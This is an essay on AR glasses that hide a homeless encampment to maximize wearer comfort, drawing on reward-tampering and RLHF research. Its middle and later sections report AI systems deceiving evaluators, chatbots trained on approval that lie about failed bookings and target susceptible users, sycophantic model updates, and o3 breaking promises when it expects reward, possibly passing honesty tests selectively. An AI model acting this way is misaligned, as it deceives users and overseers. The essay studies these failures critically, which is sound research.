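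Limits on filtering are easier to justify for people who decide on others' behalf. A juror may avoid crime news at home, but she cannot use a filter that hides the exhibits, because a defendant's freedom depends on what she sees. Council members who inspect an encampment before voting to clear it are in a similar position. A voter has much less power, and democracies generally let her use it badly. Limits are also easier to justify for filters that companies turn on by default than for those an informed adult chooses, since a default can change what thousands of people see without any of them choosing it.

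### Proposed rights over perception

O'Hagan and colleagues believe these conflicts call for new human rights. *Perceptual agency* concerns which parts of reality a person may alter, including other people and places. *Perceptual autonomy* concerns who may control what a person perceives. *Perceptual integrity* concerns how to balance free expression against people's need to trust what they see and hear. The commuter's filter raises all three issues: whether she may erase people, whether she or the company decides, and whether she can trust her view of the wall in front of her.

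The proposed rights can conflict. O'Hagan and colleagues describe someone at a sports tournament who wears a virtual rainbow to show support for LGBTQ+ people. Others could use their autonomy to hide the rainbow or replace it with an opposing message, and the authorities could block it for everyone. They suggest that some virtual additions may deserve protection as if they were real, so nobody could alter or hide them. But this would force some AR users to see messages they had not chosen. O'Hagan and colleagues also ask who should control how a town looks in AR, citing divisive flags in Northern Ireland. A majority there could approve a display that a minority found threatening.

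Critics of new rights think existing rights cover the problem. O'Hagan and colleagues cite the lawyer Susie Alegre, who argued in 2023 against creating "neurorights", proposed rights to protect the mind from technology. In her view, people first need to know the law they already have. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought and the freedom to receive information. A court could apply freedom of thought to software that manipulates a device's wearer, and the freedom to receive information to software that secretly removes things from view.

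O'Hagan and colleagues reply that the law reacts slowly and mostly punishes harm after it happens, citing the continuing problem of people taking pictures up women's skirts with phone cameras. This is a reason to act early, but legislators and courts would also need years to define and apply a new right. A better reason to doubt the existing rights is that the convention's protection for information is worded against interference by public authorities, whereas a private company hid the tents, with the commuter's permission. European judges have sometimes required governments to protect people's rights from private parties, so this gap may be smaller than the wording suggests.

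New rights would be most useful if they settled whose claim wins when a wearer wants peace and a person being edited wants to be seen. The essay does not settle this, leaving the definition and scope of the rights to a future consensus. As the rights are worded, the commuter could cite perceptual autonomy to keep her filter on, and a neighbor could cite perceptual integrity to have it switched off.

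## Why optimizing for comfort can favor changing the view over changing the world

New rights might limit what the commuter's glasses may hide, but they wouldn't change what the software is rewarded for. As long as that is the user's comfort, hiding the tents can earn the most reward, even if nobody at the company wants them hidden. A small model with invented numbers shows why.

### The choice between filtering and helping

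Let *s* be the state of the world, here the situation of the people under the bridge, and let *o* be what the commuter perceives. *C*(*o*) is the comfort she reports. *U*(*s*, *o*) is what she would value on reflection if she knew both what she saw and what was really there. *C* omits *s* because the encampment affects her comfort only through what she perceives.

Software that earns reward for *C* can change *s*, which changes *o* as well, or it can change *o* alone. Suppose that filtering out the tents costs 1, getting help to the site costs 10, and either would raise her comfort by 3:

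filter: 3 − 1 = 2

help: 3 − 10 = −7

Doing nothing scores 0, so the software filters. Rewarding comfort more heavily would not change that. If each unit of comfort counted ten times as much, filtering would score 29 and helping 20, still a gap of 9.

A reward for improving the state itself could reverse the choice. If getting help to the site earns an extra *w*, help scores 3 + *w* − 10, which beats the filter when *w* is greater than 9. Without a filter, *w* would only have to exceed 7, because the alternative would be doing nothing.

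The same arithmetic shows when filtering goes against the commuter's own wishes. If on reflection she would value help for the residents at 12, helping is worth a net 5 to her and the filter only 2. If she would value it at 5, helping is worth a net −2 and the filter is the better choice for her. Her comfort ratings would be the same in both cases.

The result also depends on the number of wearers, because helping the residents once would make the walk more pleasant for everyone who passes. With eleven wearers, helping scores 33 − 10 = 23 and filtering scores 33 − 11 = 22, so even software that optimizes only total comfort would help. But this assumes that each wearer's filter subtracts another point. If the point is subtracted only once because the company runs the same filter for everyone, filtering stays 9 points ahead however many people use it.

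### Ratings that rise while the street gets worse

Suppose the commuter rates the street out of 10 and takes off a quarter of a point for every tent she sees. Over a year the encampment grows, and the software gets better at hiding it.

| Quarter | Tents on the street | Tents she sees | Her rating | Her rating with the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
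| 3 | 28 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Her rating doubles while the number of tents grows by 60%. The filter may not have caused the growth, but it removed a complaint that might have led someone to act. If the city used such ratings to decide which streets needed attention, it would send outreach workers elsewhere.

The filter also becomes more valuable as the street gets worse. Hiding every tent would have added 5 points to her rating in the first quarter, but it adds 8 in the last. A company that sells comfort therefore has little commercial reason to want the encampment to shrink.

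### Agents that control what they see

Computer scientists described a version of this problem well over a decade before Snap began shipping its Specs. Here, an *agent* is software that chooses actions to maximize a score. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined giving an agent a *delusion box*, a programmable device that sits between the agent and the world and lets the agent change its own inputs.

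They considered four kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to maximize a reward signal, would set the box to show the highest possible reward forever. An agent with a goal would show itself whatever observations counted as success, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that sought knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because it could learn nothing about the outside world from a signal it had written itself.

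Ring and Orseau estimate that the reinforcement-learning agent will start using the box, at the latest, once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it can earn without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is 67% when *r* is 0.5 and 91% when *r* is 0.9. The more reward the agent can earn without the box, the more certain it must be that the box exists before using it, but it can eventually gain that certainty by exploring. The result applies to idealized agents that no real computer could run, and Ring and Orseau offer "arguments" for it, not full proofs.

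Much simpler agents can fail in a similar way. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes 20 simulated agents that all learned to solve a puzzle with the help of an artificial internal reward. When the researchers added a free reset action, only 4 of 20 solved it, and the average learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The paper calls this "wireheading-like", since wireheading means stimulating a reward signal directly instead of doing the task. It also acknowledges that its test for the label was weak, because an agent that is failing for other reasons has plenty of time to use the reset action.

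An agent with a delusion box fools itself, whereas a comfort filter fools the person whose rating supplies the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains why fooling the person is worse. *Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward. An agent can alter the reward function, which turns information into a score, or the information that the function receives. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

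An agent that falsifies the information its reward function receives will act less well if it has to rely on the same information. If the agent still receives accurate information separately, tampering doesn't have this drawback. In the commuter's case, the glasses' cameras still record every tent, so the software can steer her around them, while she sees the wall and bases her rating on that.

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to reach their conclusions. If no chain of causes leads from an agent's actions through its inputs to its reward, the agent has no incentive to tamper with those inputs. If there is such a chain, whether tampering is worthwhile depends on costs like the 1 and the 10 in the encampment example, so the theory does not imply that every comfort-seeking device will hide things.

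### Feedback from people who see only part of the picture

Companies often train AI systems through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behavior and the system learns to produce what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when those people cannot see everything the system did. Training then favors the behavior that looks best to them, which may not be the behavior that is best.

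For example, an assistant that installs software can hide the error message when an installation fails. If the user sees no error and assumes the installation worked, she rates it as a success, and the assistant learns to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. It occurs when a system makes people overestimate its results more than the truly best system would, and earns a higher apparent score than that system. In the fourth quarter of the table, the commuter overestimates the street by 8 points, giving it a 10 when she would otherwise give it a 2.

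In the opposite failure, which they call *overjustification*, the system gets people to underestimate it less but does worse by their real standards. A doctoral student does this by using an entire weekly meeting to prove that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Software that was really helping the encampment might spend half its budget on daily videos for the commuter, who would otherwise give it no credit.

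Lang and colleagues' central theorem is that if training selects a system that looks best but isn't, that system must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly best system that does not look best. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. They also leave out systems that act directly on what the evaluator sees, which is all a perception filter does. The theorem would cover the filter if its setting counted as part of the state, but that extends their argument to a case they set aside.

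Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the 2024 analysis as an inequality. A worse system can come out ahead only if evaluators' errors favor it by at least the real difference in quality. A filter that is only slightly worse for the commuter than an honest view therefore needs to mislead her only slightly to come out ahead.

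Suspicion can make hiding things less effective, but it also lowers a user's rating of real improvements. Suppose the commuter would give 10 to a street that is really clean and 0 to one where software has hidden the tents. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that a clean-looking street is fake, she gives it 10(1 − *p*). She gives an honest view of 32 tents a 2, so hiding them gets a lower rating than showing them only when *p* is above 80%. At that level of suspicion, she would also give less than 2 to a street that really was clean.

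Even this protection works only if she rates what she believes about the street. A comfort objective rewards how the walk feels, and she may feel calm while knowing that the wall is an illusion.

### Changing the wearer

Software can also raise comfort by changing what its user finds comfortable. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model people whose preferences shift in response to what a system does. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and he scores his first exposure to them at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at the time will convert him.

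A year of filtered walks might similarly make ordinary streets harder for the commuter to bear. Each later edit would then bring her more relief and earn the software more reward. She would sincerely want the filter, partly because using it had lowered her tolerance for unfiltered streets.

A system that looked only one step ahead would not plan to convert Bob. *MONA* (2025) develops this idea by training a system on the immediate reward for each action and building foresight into an overseer's approval. This can prevent the system from setting up a reward several steps later. But a filter produces reward immediately, so shortening the horizon would not remove the incentive to hide the tents. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with clickbait, which a recommendation system has an incentive to promote only if it ignores the trust it will lose.

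"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, such as those the person had before the system influenced them, those they had afterward, or those they have at each moment. Every answer either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of the strictest allows an action only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. Suppose a commuter would reject software that filters what they see, but would insist on keeping it after a year of use. Under this rule, the software may not start filtering. But switching the filter off after that year might also break the rule, if "doing nothing" now means leaving it on.

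A follow-up, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), accepts that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. A good teacher, for example, changes what her students enjoy. This seems right, but someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements, and they cannot decide that from the software's own reward.

### When comfort is the right goal

For some edits, comfort is all the wearer wants. Someone who softens the glare of a hospital lamp wants nothing else from the lamp. In the model, *U* depends only on *o*, so a system that raises her comfort also gives her what she values.

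In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank and believe it was all real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to enter it, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do. If he was right, people care about more than comfort.

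Later experiments complicated this conclusion. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. Of those told they were really in prison, 87% chose to stay, but so did half of those told they were really rich artists in Monaco. If people cared above all about contact with reality, nearly all of them should have left.

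De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, a preference for what one already has. People may refuse to enter Nozick's machine and refuse to leave De Brigard's because either change would disrupt their lives. The philosopher Dan Weijers (2014) tried to reduce this bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent time both in a machine and outside it. Most of Weijers's respondents refused the machine in Nozick's original question, but opinion on the stranger's case was far more evenly divided.

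People's willingness to accept an illusion also depends on the form it takes. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept the machine, but 53% would take a pill with similar effects. Glasses are less drastic than either, since the commuter keeps her job and her friends and still sees most of her street unaltered, so people who would refuse the machine might wear them. Status quo bias also makes users' choices hard to interpret, because a new user may reject a filter for being unfamiliar and a long-time user may keep it for being familiar.

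Nozick also stipulated that other people could plug into the experience machine, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after them. The people under the bridge have no such machine, so even someone who thinks that pleasant experience is all that makes a life go well could object to the commuter's filter because of what it does to those people's lives.

### Two wearers with the same ratings

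Two women might wear the glasses knowing exactly what the filter hides. One gives money to a shelter every month and wants ten quiet minutes on the way to work. The other turned on the calmer-walks setting hoping the glasses would help her do something about what upset her. Both relax when the tents disappear, even though the filter gives only the first woman what she wanted.

Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback can leave a system unable to determine what someone values, if different values would lead her to give the same feedback. When a street without tents looks the same to her as a street with hidden tents, the system cannot learn from her ratings how much the difference matters to her.

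Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting feedback in light of what the person believes. In an earlier experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators who thought it was holding the ball gave it good ratings. A system that accounted for their mistake could attribute the good ratings to holding the ball and learn to hold it. Likewise, if the commuter believed the street was empty, the software could infer that she liked empty streets rather than filters.

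This would help a wearer who was mistaken, but neither of the two women is mistaken. Lang and Forré also acknowledge that nobody can model a person's beliefs exactly and that some ambiguity can remain. It would be simpler to ask each woman whether she wants the tents hidden if the people stay there, and to ask again after she has spent some time without the filter.

### Possible repairs

**Rewarding the state.** The most direct fix is to add the *w* from the model, so that the software is rewarded for what happens under the bridge. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposed a similar fix for the delusion box. The agent would score its model of the world instead of its observations, so it would gain nothing by falsifying them. The model has to be accurate, though. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a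 pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

Deciding what to measure is harder. Suppose the software earns 10 points when there are no tents left, and a call to the police subtracts 2. Housing everyone scores 3 + 10 − 10 = 3, while having the camp cleared scores 3 + 10 − 2 = 11. The software would then have the camp cleared, which changes the world but leaves the residents worse off than the filter did. Measuring how the residents were doing would avoid this, but somebody would have to collect that information, probably by asking them, because the glasses can't get it by passing under a bridge twice a day.

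The company could let the commuter see the street without the filter before she rates the software. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea by training some shopping chatbots on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning how a purchase had turned out. In a study with 200 people, these chatbots and conventionally trained ones got nearly equal ratings at first. Once the participants learned whether the product met their needs, the conventional chatbots' average rating fell to 2.65 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the others. Regret was also more common with the conventional chatbots, at 64% compared with 23%.

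A shopper soon finds out whether her television has the right resolution, but the commuter may never learn what happened to the people she did not see, even if she takes her glasses off every Friday. If the software can predict when she will check, it could suggest a different route on Fridays. A year of filtering may also have changed her reactions, so her rating of an unfiltered view might differ from the one she would have given at the start.

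Li and colleagues propose having a second AI read the full record of what an agent did and look for deception. A separate verifier checks the second AI's accusations and penalizes the agent for those it confirms. Li and colleagues prove that this can keep an agent honest if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's expected error, even in the worst case, stays below half the reward for a correct accusation. Applying this safeguard to glasses that can hide people from a commuter's view would require recording unedited video of everyone the commuter passes.

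In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing an agent's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world, where deliberate influence could easily do harm, by ignoring any benefit the agent gains through them. In their example, a robot can reach an ice cream sooner if it pushes a person off a path and into a river. Their method calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the robot gains nothing by pushing.

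For the glasses, this method would calculate the commuter's comfort as if the filter were off. Hiding the tents would then score 0 − 1 = −1, but help would still score −7, so the software would do nothing. The method removes a reason to deceive her but doesn't add a reason to help anyone. Farquhar and colleagues warn that it also doesn't prevent harmful side effects, and that experiments generally can't identify the multi-step effects it needs to calculate.

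Penalizing every change to the wearer's view would also penalize edits that soften glare or make a crowd bearable. Even a perfectly loyal assistant might sometimes need to hide things. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is, could remove incentives for deception that exist in RLHF. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best assistant in such a game may still withhold information. It may do so to signal something only it knows, to learn what the person prefers from her reaction, or to spare her a confusing choice. The second reason disappears if she can tell the assistant what she wants, which favors glasses that ask before hiding anything.

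### Loyal to the wearer, harmful to others

Suppose all of this worked, and the glasses pursued exactly what the commuter would value on reflection. If she still wanted the tents hidden, the glasses would hide them. The filter would be worth 2 to her. If the residents lost 5 because she no longer gave them money or noticed when one of them was ill, the total would be −3, but a system that served only her would not count their loss. If she wanted the camp gone and didn't care how, the system might call the police for her.

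Protecting the residents would require an objective that includes them directly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) gives a small example. The title refers to computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. In a simulated world, a neural network can pursue its own task or bring water to people who need it. Balogh defines harm by what happens to the recipient, not by what anyone reports. Whenever an acceptable action exists, a veto blocks harmful ones, however much reward they would earn. A fixed *w* offers less protection, because a large enough gain in comfort or saving in cost can outweigh it.

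The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, but the test environment was very simple. Each network received a fixed description, with 27 possible combinations, that covered everything relevant about who needed help, how urgently, and whether the water was safe. A witness or sensor also had to make the recipient's condition visible. On a real street, someone would have to decide whether being overlooked is a harm. If it is, the veto would stop the commuter from using software to hide the tents, even though she may look away from them. Otherwise, the software could keep hiding them.

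## What AI systems trained on user approval have done

No one appears to have trained a perception filter on its wearers' comfort and published what the filter learned to hide. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots, which companies train partly on what users say they like. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much *sycophancy*. Some of the findings apply to perception filters better than others, because a filter changes what its wearer sees rather than what she reads.

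### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when training rewards only the user's approval. The chatbot, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, training made the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot began the next round.

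Some simulated users wanted a therapist chatbot to support them in doing something harmful, such as taking drugs. Others were unsure whether to try something risky, asked political questions, or wanted help booking a trip. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft, agreeing with extreme political views, and leaving out the risks of what users were considering. The booking tool always failed, and the chatbot responded by telling users that the booking had succeeded, carrying on as if it had never tried, or suggesting that they might not want to travel after all.

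The booking task is closest to the commuter's situation, because the users could not see the tool fail and rated the chatbot on what it told them. Lang and colleagues had described the same kind of failure in theory, with an assistant that hides error messages. Unlike the commuter, a real traveler would find out at the airport that the booking had failed.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so they tested a version in which 98% of the simulated users preferred sound advice and 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to distinguish the two groups by details in their background descriptions, and gave the majority sound advice and the rest harmful encouragement. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

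Glasses trained in this way could hide the tents only from wearers who relax when they don't see them. That may be what those wearers want, but it would make the behavior hard to find. If 2% of wearers received such edits and the company picked 50 testers at random, there would be about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that no tester received any.

The remedies worked poorly. The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. The therapist chatbot remained nearly as harmful but scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so this remedy mainly made the problem harder to detect.

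The researchers also had a second AI model read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered more users away from making them, which was harder for the second model to recognize as harmful. Similarly, if a reviewer stopped the glasses from painting false walls, the software might instead keep the tents out of the commuter's sight by suggesting a different street.

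These experiments show that models can learn through training to find and exploit weaknesses in users' feedback. The researchers built those weaknesses into simulated users and tested no real people, so the experiments don't show how common such weaknesses are.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had been trained with feedback from real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. On Sunday it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

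OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this change and others together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

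honest: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattering: 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 6 + 3*w*

Training favors the honest reply as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, it favors flattery, even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Williams and colleagues' training runs are therefore better evidence about the cause, but the withdrawn update better supports the claim that the problem can get past a company's checks and reach the public. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

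Those checks had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in advance liked it, and none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

A trial of comfort glasses would probably look just as good, since wearers would be rating what the software had improved. Expert testers would also find it harder to sense that something was wrong, because they would see an ordinary brick wall, whereas GPT-4o's testers could read its odd replies.

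### Flattery in everyday advice

The withdrawn update was unusually blatant, but milder sycophancy was already common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from several companies. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. Members of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers 51% of the time.

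The Decoder quotes one case in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human answer was that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and faulted the park for not providing cans.

The researchers then measured how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply. In a third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had told to treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified.

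| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, with the flattering reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher. In the live chats, they were 13% more inclined to use the flattering chatbot again. When they described the chatbot in their own words, they called the flattering version objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

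The main weakness of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues is that they compared flattering replies only with disapproving ones. Part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic, and without a neutral chatbot, the experiments could not separate that from the effect of flattery. They also measured people's intentions immediately after a single exchange and did not check whether anyone later apologized.

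The effect on conscience may not apply to the glasses, because a flattering chatbot tells someone that she behaved well, while the commuter's filter doesn't comment on her behavior. The preference for the flattering version is more likely to apply. People gave higher ratings to a chatbot that made them less considerate toward someone who had no say in the ratings. The flattering replies also mentioned that other person and their point of view less often. The people under the bridge are in a similar position, since they lose the commuter's attention and have no say in how the glasses are rated.

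In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much. A notice that AI has edited the street might therefore do little good, particularly if it did not show what was missing. But people in the experiment were told only who had supposedly written the reply, not that it was flattering. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) suggested, but did not test, that people might stop preferring flattery once they could recognize it, just as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

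### When a chatbot confirms a delusion

In the most serious cases, chatbots have agreed with users' delusions. In December 2021 a young Englishman, Jaswant Singh Chail, told an AI companion called Sarai that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai assured him that he was well trained and that the plan could work. He then went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) uses the case to argue that a delusion can be distributed between a person and a chatbot. Osler builds on a theory that the tools people think with can become part of their thinking. In the standard example, a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook so completely that it functions as his memory. Osler thinks a chatbot can serve as both such a tool and a conversation partner whose agreement makes a private belief feel shared.

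This is a philosophical argument illustrated by a court case. Chail had a clinical diagnosis, and one case cannot show whether he would have stayed at home without the chatbot.

Glasses that filter perception would fit the first of these roles even better than a chatbot does. Osler lists several things that bind a tool closely to its user's thinking, including a rich flow of information, trust, personalization and being easy to use without noticing it. The glasses would have all of them. The filter alone could not talk with its user, but glasses increasingly come with a talking assistant. If the commuter asked whether anyone was under the bridge, an assistant trained on her comfort might say that nobody was, confirming the false view the glasses had given her.

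Clinical reports describe people, some with no recorded history of severe mental illness, who developed grandiose or paranoid delusions that a chatbot had validated and elaborated. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan suggest that these cases are the visible extreme of a broader effect, in which many more people loosen the standards they use to decide what is real and whom to believe. The reports are evidence that such delusions occur, but they cannot show how often, and the step from patients to the wider population is a hypothesis.

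The withdrawn GPT-4o update could in principle help test it. Some members of online communities that hold spiritual beliefs about AI say their outlook changed during that period. But Pollak and colleagues say nobody has yet managed to measure whether such experiences became more common. That same month, ChatGPT also gained the ability to remember earlier conversations, so an increase would have at least two possible explanations.

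The paper outlines three possible futures for shared reality. In the first, *atomization*, each person forms a small closed world with one or more AI systems and has private standards for what counts as true. In the second, groups gather around elaborate belief systems that make sense to their members but cannot support a wider public life. In the third, *cosmopoiesis*, institutions adapt until people share standards of evidence again, or at least a way to map their disagreements.

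Pollak and colleagues don't assign probabilities to these futures or discuss edited vision. Filters would make atomization harder to reverse, because people could no longer settle a disagreement about the encampment by going to the bridge together and looking.

### Signs of improvement

Training need not make a model sycophantic. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also notes a drawback in the other direction, "wet blanket" responses. Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures probably overstate how much the best current models flatter people.

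Users can also ask for candor. OpenAI pointed out that people can give ChatGPT their own instructions, and said it was working on letting them choose among personalities. These options help people who suspect they are being flattered, but many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the flattering chatbot was objective. Similarly, the commuter could tell her glasses to show her everything if she had reason to think they were leaving things out.

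Companies have their own reasons to avoid obvious flattery. OpenAI acknowledged that it can make people uncomfortable or distressed, and promised to treat such behavior as grounds for stopping a release. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it keeps users coming back. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update suggests that this is too pessimistic about flattery users can recognize, though it may still be right about milder flattery. The GPT-4o version they tested dated from November 2024, months before the withdrawn update, and it already told people who were in the wrong that they had done nothing wrong.

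Good test scores also don't show why a model behaves well, a limitation that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examine in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model may behave well because its developers want it to, or because it expects a reward from the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

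To test whether a model followed its grader or its developers, researchers made two copies of it and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one way of writing code and the developers another, and the second copy learned the reverse. If both copies wrote code the way they believed the grader liked, the model was following the grader. The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

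They repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
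|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The second column shows that the later version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on what it expected to be rewarded for. The later version looks more honest if judged by the third column alone.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and their rewards came from automated graders rather than user approval. The result is therefore weak evidence of how public chatbots treat people, and only indirect evidence about glasses. But it suggests that a filter with the same tendency could pass an inspection by leaving the tents visible whenever it detected an honesty test, then hide them on the commuter's next walk.

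### Omissions that nobody notices

Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, so anyone who found a reply absurd could reread it, show it to a friend or complain to the company. If software leaves something out, users may have nothing to show anyone. The speed daters did not detect the changes to their partners' smiles, and most participants in the experiment that moved hostile posts on X noticed no effect on their experience.

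The company would still learn of some omissions because they hurt the wearer. If the commuter tripped over a tent she could not see, she would complain, and the company would probably make its glasses show obstacles in her path. But it would hear no such complaint about a tent ten meters away or a sick man she walked past. Complaints would therefore lead the company to hide people more safely, but give it little reason to hide fewer of them.

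Most of the people who could report the other omissions are not customers. A colleague without glasses might mention the tents, and the man under the bridge knows he is there, but neither rates the software. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI was monitoring the reactions of the same people who received the flattery.

Omissions should be easier to detect than flattery in one respect. There is no record of the balanced answer a chatbot should have given, so judging sycophancy takes human opinions or another AI model. Glasses film the street before they edit it, so their maker could compare the two pictures and count the people the software removed, without relying on wearers to notice. But it would have to decide to do so while its ratings looked excellent. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before April 2025, but the company added it to its release tests only after the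 flattering update had gone out.

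## Design rules and laws that could preserve a common view

The company that makes the commuter's glasses could show her what its software hides, even if no law required it. Some ways of doing this would cost the company very little, but others would reduce the calm she wanted when she turned the setting on.

### Showing what is missing

The software could mark whatever it removes, for example with a thin outline around each hidden tent. The outlines would give a commuter reason to doubt that a wall is as bare as it looks. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues liked such outlines in short sessions, but someone who passes thirty of them every morning may soon stop noticing them.

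Virtual objects need a visible mark even when their graphics are crude. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, argues that people accept a crudely drawn virtual object as part of their surroundings if sight, sound and touch agree, just as they accept barely visible furniture in a dark room. He wants the virtual products that advertisers place in a wearer's view to glow or shimmer. An outline would similarly mark real objects that software removes from view.

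If the glasses dimmed the tents to a pale gray instead of deleting them, the wearer could still count them and notice a man lying on the ground, though she would get less relief. Cheng and colleagues have tried similar effects, but only in virtual rooms. Dimming could still harm the residents, since players in Köbis and colleagues' games were less generous even to people whose faces were only blurred. A filter that dimmed the tents but left faces unchanged might avoid that.

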